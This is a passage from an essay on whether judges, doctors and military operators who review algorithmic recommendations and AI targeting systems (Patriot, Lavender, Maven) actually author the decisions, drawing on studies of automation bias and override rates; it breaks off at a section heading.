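The Kentucky figures show how much a recommendation can influence people who often reject it. Out of every 100 low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, about 31 would have received lenient bail anyway, and about 15 more received it after the law changed. Judges still overrode the recommendation for the remaining 54 or so. Up to a third of their agreements might not have happened without the new law, but the record doesn't show which ones.

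Judges may still have authored those decisions. Suppose a judge believes a defendant is harmless but would have jailed him last year for fear of bad press. This year the recommendation protects her from blame, so she releases him. The recommendation made the difference, but the release is *more* hers than the detention would have been, because it follows from what she thinks of the defendant. Another judge has no opinion about the defendant and releases him because nobody can blame her for it. Like the reviewer who approves a denial to protect her monthly score, she has authored only her choice to follow the recommendation.

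Both kinds of reasoning appear in Esthappan's (2024) *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, which draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts and observations of hearings in one of them. Judge Hall described a victim who wants the defendant locked up. "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification", he said of the score, meaning for going against the victim's wishes. He seems to have reached his own view first and cited the score afterwards. Judge Brown said he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agrees, but turns straight to the number when he has just run into court and hasn't read the file.

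Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores when it suits them and otherwise set them aside, often to justify harsh decisions. Judges opened many hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided the court's decisions. When they departed from a score, they usually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a few words about the case. In one hearing, a public defender asked for release because his client's score was low, and Judge Garcia interrupted to order detention because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She also described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, so she departed from scores in both directions. Hall's example also involves leniency, which makes me less sure that harshness is the main pattern.

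These are mostly judges' own accounts, and people are not always right about why they decided something. Esthappan didn't measure how the scores affected outcomes. But the interviews show that one judge can use a score in different ways on the same day. Judge Miller compared following a score to letting a Tesla steer itself, with the driver's hands still on the wheel. On a quiet morning, Judge Brown might read a file, work out why the score is high, agree with it and detain the defendant. That afternoon, when the court is busy, he might detain another defendant after reading only the score. The court's data would record both decisions as agreements, even though he considered only the first defendant's case.

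## Clinicians who receive diagnostic suggestions

In medicine, a biopsy or a panel of specialists can often establish the right answer, so researchers can insert errors among the suggestions that doctors receive and directly measure how often doctors catch them. Detention decisions are harder to test this way because a judge who detains a man never learns whether he would have come back to court.

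### Planting wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated it. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all right, so that the radiologists would come to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

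| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist had to reject the suggestion to grade any of the 12 mammograms correctly, so the inexperienced group rejected at least 20% of the wrong suggestions and the very experienced group at least 46%. The true rates may be a little higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong grade and then choose another wrong one.

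Sánchez warns against applying these figures to hospitals. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, a far higher rate than any system in clinical use would produce, and no patient depended on the readings. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because the radiologists may have taken less care than usual, but people also tend to catch more errors when errors are common.

Doctors defer to human experts as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received wrong advice from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received only unaltered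 advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

Software can also mislead by leaving something out. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% when they read alone and 39% with the AI. The readers had no suggestion to refuse in these cases and had to notice that one was missing.

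### Radiologists who did not give way

Very experienced doctors sometimes resist wrong suggestions completely. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans to check for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Commercial software had marked suspected aneurysms, and in half of the scans at least one mark was wrong. Each radiologist read every scan once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

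The software had wrongly marked some spots as aneurysms. Without the marks, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at those spots. With the marks, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

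Deferring to the software did help the inexperienced radiologists find real aneurysms. They found 69% of them without it and all of them with it. A hospital might accept some unnecessary scans in return.

Three people per group is too few to show that experience protects radiologists in general, and Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much worse, possibly because an aneurysm mark is easier to check than a grade for a whole mammogram, which gives the reader less to inspect. The mark points to a particular spot, and half of the scans with wrong marks had an ordinary loop in a blood vessel there, which an expert can recognise. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may also explain why AI has helped doctors more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested this directly.

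Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. In that case, they would have looked at the artery carefully and formed a view of it, but the follow-up scan would not reflect that view.

Clinicians who agree with an AI more often aren't necessarily deferring to it more. In Goh, Du and colleagues' *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a laboratory study in Singapore, senior doctors agreed with the AI in 84% of cases and trainees in about 81%. The AI raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points for junior trainees and 4.3 for final-year trainees, but by only 1.6 for senior doctors, a change that could be due to chance. The senior doctors may have agreed with the AI more often because they were more often right.

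### When it is wise to hold out

Deference may be the best policy if the software is good, even though the planted errors make it look like a failing. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear doctors diagnose 100 eardrum images, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI system's answer on the screen. The AI diagnosed 95 of the images correctly. Working alone, the professors were right 79% of the time, the senior residents 65% and the junior residents 54%.

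| Doctors | First diagnosis differed from the AI's | Accepted the AI's answer | Right after accepting | Right after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 50 (66%) | 96% | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 157 (84%) | 97% | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 188 (80%) | 95% | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| All | 499 | 395 (79%) | 96% | 33 of 104 (32%) |

Even the professors were wrong more often than right when they rejected the AI's answer. With the AI's help, the three groups averaged between 87% and 94%. A doctor who copied every AI answer would have scored higher than all three averages.

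The doctors did have some sense of when to refuse, however. When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, it was right in at most 46 of 499 cases (9%), but after a refusal the doctors were right 32% of the time. They accepted a wrong AI answer 16 times and replaced one with the right answer 33 times, so they refused at least two-thirds of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with. They refused at most 16% of the right ones. Most of their refusals were still mistakes because the AI was right about nine times as often as it was wrong in these disagreements.

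A veto offers little protection when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. The AI was wrong about five images, so the 13 doctors received 65 wrong answers in total. Up to 16 of these matched the doctor's own first answer, and the doctors corrected no more than five of those.

The study has weaknesses. The doctors always used the AI second, so they may have improved in the meantime. Some of their changes had nothing to do with the AI, since in 33 cases they moved from a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with the right one. The researchers used only images on which two experts had agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The doctors spent a median of three seconds on each image, with or without the AI.

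When most of the radiologists disagreed with the software in Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues' *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), they were usually right. The children had osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle-bone disease, and repeated fractures can make their bones look unusual. The commercial software was not specifically trained on such patients. It was right about 75% of examinations, compared with an average of 83% for seven radiologists reading alone. At least five of the seven contradicted the software in 86 instances, and the majority was right in 76 of them (88%).

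The 88% isn't directly comparable with the ear doctors' 32%. The radiologists made these readings before they saw the software's output, so they disagreed with it without rejecting its advice. Five radiologists who agree are also more reliable than one. But most of the difference probably comes from the software, as a calculation shows.

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p* and the software with probability *q*, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The chance that the doctor is the one who is right is

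*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and her software is right 95% of the time. In 100 cases, she alone will be right about four times and the software alone 19 times, so her answer should prevail in only 17% of their disagreements. If the software is right 75% of the time, she alone will be right 20 times and the software alone 15 times, so her answer should prevail in 57%. Her skill is the same in both situations, but standing by her first answer is usually correct only with the less accurate software.

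To decide whether to keep her own diagnosis when the software disagrees, she therefore needs to know how accurate it is *for patients like this one*. Earlier research had put the fracture software's accuracy in adults at about 90%. A radiologist who relied on that figure would have trusted the software too much with these children.

She can also do better than the formula if she knows what kinds of mistakes she and the software tend to make. The radiologists often saw fractures that weren't there, while the software missed about twice as many real fractures as they did. When they read the images again with the software's output, they withdrew many of their false alarms but still overruled the software in most cases where it had missed a fracture. Their accuracy rose to 91%, better than either had achieved alone. When they changed a reading to match the software, the change was correct 83%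 of the time, even though the software was less accurate overall than they were.

This is close to what people hope for when they give an expert a veto. But Pauling and colleagues recorded only what the radiologists marked. A radiologist may have withdrawn a fracture because the unmarked image made her look again and she saw that the bone had healed, or only because the software hadn't marked it. Her final reading came from her own judgment of the bone only in the first case.

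### Right about the lesion, wrong about the patient

A doctor can refuse a suggestion in one part of a decision and follow it in another. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases. The residents read a written description of each scan and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. They then assigned a BI-RADS grade and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan in a few months. Half of the estimates they saw were deliberately wrong.

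Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. More advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 91% and 89% overall.

The residents graded 93 cases correctly despite a wrong estimate. In about 18 of these (19.4%), they still chose the next step that fitted the estimate. They gave a wrong grade but chose the right next step in only 4.3% of evaluations.

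Suppose a resident reads a description of an irregular mass and grades it as suspicious, which would normally mean a biopsy. The AI estimates a low chance of cancer, and she recommends another scan in a few months instead. She authored the grade, because she based it on the description and it went against the AI's estimate. The recommendation is harder to credit to her. If the estimate had convinced her that the mass was probably harmless, she should have lowered the grade too. She didn't, so it seems that the AI's estimate determined the patient's care and her own judgment affected only the recorded grade.

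She might say that she was compromising between her own view and the AI's. If she did weigh the two, the recommendation is hers, though it is a bad one. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest instead that residents handed over responsibility because the number reassured them, but the study didn't measure their reasons. Some residents may not have known what to do about a suspicious mass, since residents chose the wrong next step in 16% of cases even when the estimate was right. Each resident also saw only one version of each case, so we can't be sure that any of the 18 would have chosen differently with a correct estimate.

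A hospital that logged only the grades would count these 18 cases as successful refusals, even though in a real clinic a patient with cancer could still go without a biopsy.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

The usual worry about medication alerts is that doctors override too many of them. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn her that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. She can change the order or override the alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

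More recent figures for single alerts vary. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times (60%) and deferred it to the next visit another 15% of the time. The reasons they selected most often were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible reasons, but a doctor can just as easily select "will review chart" without intending to review it.

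A high override rate may be justified. At one large academic hospital, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have dismissed about 44 of the 48. A doctor who dismissed all 48 unread would have had almost the same override rate but missed about four clinically significant ones. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

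According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, doctors can get into the habit of dismissing alerts and overlook ones that could prevent harm. Refusing can therefore be as automatic as approving. An 87% rejection rate doesn't by itself show that doctors are judging a system's warnings independently, because some may have stopped reading them.

Automatic refusal doesn't affect authorship the way automatic approval does, though. The doctor chose the drug before the alert appeared, so if she dismisses the alert unread, the prescription is still hers, but she hasn't judged whether the interaction is dangerous.

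*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency medicine to 52% in family and internal medicine. The patient's history seems to explain much of the variation. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only about 4% of alerts for other patients. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would tolerate it again, or they may have renewed familiar prescriptions without much thought.

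### What happens with real patients

The alert figures come from ordinary practice, but the studies of planted suggestions, eardrums and fractures were exercises that affected nobody's treatment. The largest trial with real patients that Sánchez reviews had much more encouraging results for AI than the exercises did. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readings. The programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 by the standard method, and did so with 44% less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI.

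Radiologists' tendency to follow wrong suggestions therefore doesn't mean that they do worse with AI overall. But the Swedish figures measure radiologists and software together, and if the software is good enough, the combination can succeed even when the radiologists catch few of its errors. So the trial supports using AI in screening, but we can't tell from it who authored the readings.

Clinicians who hold the veto can also overlook software failures in ordinary use. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to an infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor's power to dismiss alerts doesn't help with the missed cases,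 because the software gives her nothing to dismiss. She also sees one patient at a time, so she has no easy way to discover that it misses most cases.

### A system more accurate than its reviewer

In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison of physicians with its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*. The system works through a simulated case step by step, asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

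The physicians worked alone, whereas hospitals would normally give the most difficult cases to specialists or teams, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Microsoft also tested the system and the physicians separately, so nobody was reviewing the system's answers, but we can estimate what a veto would do. If the errors of the system and the physicians with references were unrelated, then in 100 of the difficult cases both would be right about 30 times, only the system 53 times, only the physician six times and neither 11 times. A physician who insisted on her own diagnosis whenever they disagreed would spare six patients a wrong diagnosis and give one to 53 others.

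There is some evidence that doctors waste good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with conventional references alone and the others with GPT-4, a much older language model, as well. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial didn't test these explanations.

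If accuracy were all that mattered, a physician who was much less accurate than the system should almost never use her veto. She could reach that policy by good judgment, after looking at the system's record. She would then have authored the decision to rely on the system, but not the diagnoses, just as a family doctor doesn't author a pathologist's finding by passing it on. Most patients would presumably care more about whether a diagnosis was correct than about whether their doctor authored it.

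The veto would still be useful when the physician has information that the system lacks. She may notice that the file belongs to another patient, or that this patient has a rare disease that nobody has tested the software on. Such refusals could be worthwhile even if they were very rare. She would have to check for particular kinds of failure, which she could do without working out each diagnosis herself.

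The physician also helps make treatment decisions, which Microsoft's comparison didn't test. Suppose the system correctly finds a slow-growing cancer in a man of 88. Whether to operate depends partly on how he feels about spending weeks in hospital. If the physician talks to him and they decide against surgery, she has helped to author that decision, even if she has never rejected a diagnosis from the system.

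## Military operators who approve machine-selected targets

A soldier who doubts a machine's choice of target may have a minute or less to decide, whereas a doctor who doubts a machine's suggestion can usually look at the scan again. People can die whether the soldier wrongly approves the target or wrongly rejects it.

Military systems use both objection and approval. The Patriot, an American air-defense system, can be set to fire unless an operator objects. Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza, and Maven, which the United States has used in Iran, only help to pick out people or places as possible targets, and a person has to approve an attack.

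The evidence is much thinner than it is for judges and doctors. Official inquiries examined the Patriot's accidents in 2003. Public information about Lavender comes mainly from unnamed intelligence officers, who estimated how long they spent on each target, and from the Israeli military, which disputes their account. Public information about Maven comes mostly from press reports. None of these militaries appears to have published how many targets its personnel rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate an override rate.

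### Two friendly aircraft

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system over more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system won't fire unless an operator authorizes it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile already in flight.

Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes about identity are more likely. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement, and after the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely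 on the automatic mode.

On March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

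The ministry says the crew launched the missile, so this may have been a case of approval rather than objection. The second accident is clearer. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system engaged anything. They put launchers on standby so that the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target but hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

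If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The director gave the order that caused the launch, but he had only decided to get ready. People at the controls could have aborted the missile, so they had a veto throughout.

Several people might have vetoed the launches that downed a US Navy jet. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported US Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Extra reviewers add little protection if the same false track misleads all of them.

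An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### When nearly everything in the sky is friendly

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were the friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes.

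The software could have been extremely accurate and still produced this result. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would have raised about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew who knew that the software correctly identified 99.995% of friendly flights might assume that any alarm was almost certainly real, when the chance was only about nine in 11.

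The 11 engagements include only the alarms that led to a launch. If crews rejected other false alarms, the total omits them, so the 18% doesn't measure the software's error rate or how often crews refused.

Crews had little preparation for rejecting the system's targets. The Ministry of Defence found that they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The battery that shot down the Tornado was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

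The Army had reason to know that the software made such mistakes. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had shown it misclassifying targets, but that this information was never included in operators' training. Hawley, whose study was requested by the commander of the Army's air-defense center, attributed the accidents partly to automation bias. But he warned against blaming the operators too much, because designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to people without establishing whether people could do it. He later wrote that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

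He does not conclude that the Army should abolish the automatic mode. In an attack by many missiles at once, operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because none of the nine enemy missiles caused damage. Firing by default makes sense when nearly everything the radar picks out is an enemy missile, but in 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

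The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system fires (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Because operators must now approve a shot rather than object to it, a distracted crew can no longer fire by doing nothing. The setting doesn't help them tell a Tornado jet from a missile. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found in three successive user tests that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

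The Patriot operators made at least part of the judgment that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. They chose to defend themselves because they believed a missile was coming, but that belief came from a symbol on a screen, and they had neither the information nor the training to question it.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

Lavender is software that selects people as potential targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. It reported that the software gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software is trained on data about known members to find people with similar characteristics, such as communication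 patterns. Anyone who scores above a threshold becomes a potential target. The officers said that, at its peak, the software had marked 37,000 people.

The officers said the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were right about the person's connection to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

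One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the review had been reduced to about 20 seconds per target, in which he checked that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a female target was probably a mistake. Hearing the target's voice was enough to confirm the sex. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After this check, a strike still required a separate assessment of the expected civilian deaths.

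By B.'s account, this was rubber-stamping, except that he would have refused to approve a female target. He therefore did make a judgment that could have led to refusal. But listening to the target's voice, even at length, would not have revealed the most common mistake he described, in which a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or some other man.

B. nevertheless defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". The argument is serious, because a grieving officer who examines every file may reject too few. Another officer argued that it wasn't worth spending an analyst's time on a junior militant. Both men had reasons for relying on Lavender in general, but those reasons don't amount to a view about any particular person on the list.

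The officers are unnamed, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their account. They worked in particular units in the first weeks of the war, so the 20-second figure may not apply to the rest of the army or to later periods.

### What an error in ten would mean

An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The Lieber Institute, a center at West Point that studies the law of war, similarly concluded that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

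The true number could be quite different. If the sample contained 400 people, the error rate could plausibly have been between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. The officers also said the threshold kept changing, and a lower one would probably lead to more mistakes. And 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked.

Refusals could have removed some of these errors. Suppose that a fifth of the 3,700 people Lavender wrongly marked were women, and that officers checked only whether each target was male. They would have refused 740 targets, an override rate of 2%. Every refusal would have been correct, so no other set of refusals at that rate could have caught more errors. The officers would still have approved all 2,960 wrongly marked men.

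Refusals could also have helped correct the software if someone had recorded the reasons for them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defense research institute RUSI, noted that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

The 10% covers only mistakes about identity, so it excludes civilians killed in attacks on men whom Lavender identified correctly. Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed junior militants at home with their families, and that it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one.

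### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and doesn't select targets. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is a militant.

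In a longer explanation (2024, last updated October 2026), the IDF describes Lavender as one input among several. Under its procedures, an analyst must identify each target from the intelligence, and a person's presence in the database can't be the only basis. A second intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

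If officers followed these procedures, the strikes had human authors. An analyst who examines the sources and concludes that a man commands a rocket unit is the author of that identification, even if Lavender flagged him. The commander who weighs the identification against the danger to the neighbours is the author of the decision to attack.

But the procedures set out what officers were supposed to do, while the six officers were describing what they did. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argues that the two accounts are partly compatible for this reason. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, he suggests that the army built these tools to assist analysts but, under the pressure of the first weeks, began using them to validate targets. He points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. A former military lawyer replied beneath the article that Elliott had relied too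 heavily on unnamed sources, and that automated tools can help an army comply with the law.

The denial that the IDF predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by one of its own officers, which Abraham cites. The officer, who headed a military AI center, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also insisted that people of flesh and blood make the decisions.

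Elliott also cites the Israeli academic Tal Mimran's claim that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the machine proposes. This is the closest thing to an override rate in the public debate about Lavender, but it includes no number and could mean they reject one target in 1,000 or one in three.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone footage and other data into a prioritized list of targets for commanders. It helped select about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) put the number of targets struck in 24 hours at more than 1,000.

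These numbers don't show how long anyone spent on a target. Many teams can work at once, and planners may have studied some targets for months before the war. The average would be less than a minute and a half per target (24 hours divided by 1,000) only if one person had approved all of them in sequence, starting that morning.

We can't tell from the totals how many targets commanders refused, either. Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* reports that the US credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day, and that US forces struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. At that pace, the systems would have generated about 38,000. The 25,000 or so that weren't struck might include duplicates and targets waiting for an aircraft, as well as any that a commander turned down.

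If commanders refused very few targets, errors would matter a great deal. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those tests measured object recognition, such as telling a truck from a tree, which is only one part of choosing a target, and the system may have improved since.

An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek reports that press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June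 that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

The reported causes have different implications for whoever approved the strike. If the file was out of date and nothing in it suggested a school, even a careful reviewer might have approved the strike. If someone had warned that children were there, either the warning never reached the person with the power to refuse, or that person had a reason to refuse. Over-reliance would mean that the reviewer could have found the mistake but didn't look. Without an official finding, we can't say which happened, or whether Maven put the school on its list.

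### Commanders who set the thresholds

If the person who approves a target hasn't really judged it, someone may have judged it earlier. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado fit them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Whoever chose the broad criteria had decided what would count as a missile before the crew saw the symbol.

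Abraham's sources describe commanders making and then changing such choices during the war. On days without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at officers to bring more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. B. also said that the army could kill up to 15 civilians along with a junior militant in the first week, and that this limit then fell to five and later rose again. The IDF denies approving strikes by category or setting acceptable harm in this way.

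A commander who lowers the threshold from 80 to 70 has decided that people who score in the seventies may be attacked. If he knows that more of them will be innocent, he has also decided to accept that. But he has not judged any of them individually. He is like the teacher who tells a language model to reward essays that argue well, because in both cases the software still determines which cases meet the standard.

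A limit on civilian deaths is more like an answer key. If the limit is 15 and the estimate for a house is 12, the rule already determines that those 12 deaths won't prevent the strike. The commander who set the limit authored that part of the decision, and the officer who compares the two numbers adds nothing to it. (The estimate itself may be wrong. Abraham reports that software also miscounted the people in each house.)

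If the officers' account is accurate, a man who borrowed his brother's phone could have died without anyone judging that he was a militant. The commander accepted that some such men would die, and the officer confirmed only that this one was male. The commander may deserve more blame than the officer because he chose the policy and could have changed it. The commander can be fully answerable for the man's death even though he did not select the man as a target.

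In a follow-up article in +972 Magazine, experts on law and AI warfare rejected the idea that a machine had escaped its operators' control. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that the problem lay partly in how the army used the systems, and that "those are human decisions".

The people who make these decisions aren't always senior. One of Abraham's sources said that he once, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. He authored that decision much more clearly than B. authored any strike he approved in 20 seconds.

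Dividing the work in this way may also leave nobody who meets the tracing condition, which requires one person to understand the system and to see that others may hold them responsible. B. knew about the borrowed phones, but commanders had told officers to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order. The commanders were responsible for that instruction, but may not have known how often phones changed hands.

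### What the United Nations agreed

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

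Drafting will begin under the agreement, but the experts have yet to decide what the rules will require of a human operator. Rules about autonomous weapons could apply to a Patriot in automatic mode but not to Lavender or Maven, since neither of those launches anything. Shoker and Dorsey similarly complain that AI companies' promises not to support fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the software that already helps choose targets. If the drafters require a person to approve each attack, they will have to decide whether listening to a man's voice for 20 seconds is enough.

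## What refusing may cost and what the reviewer must know

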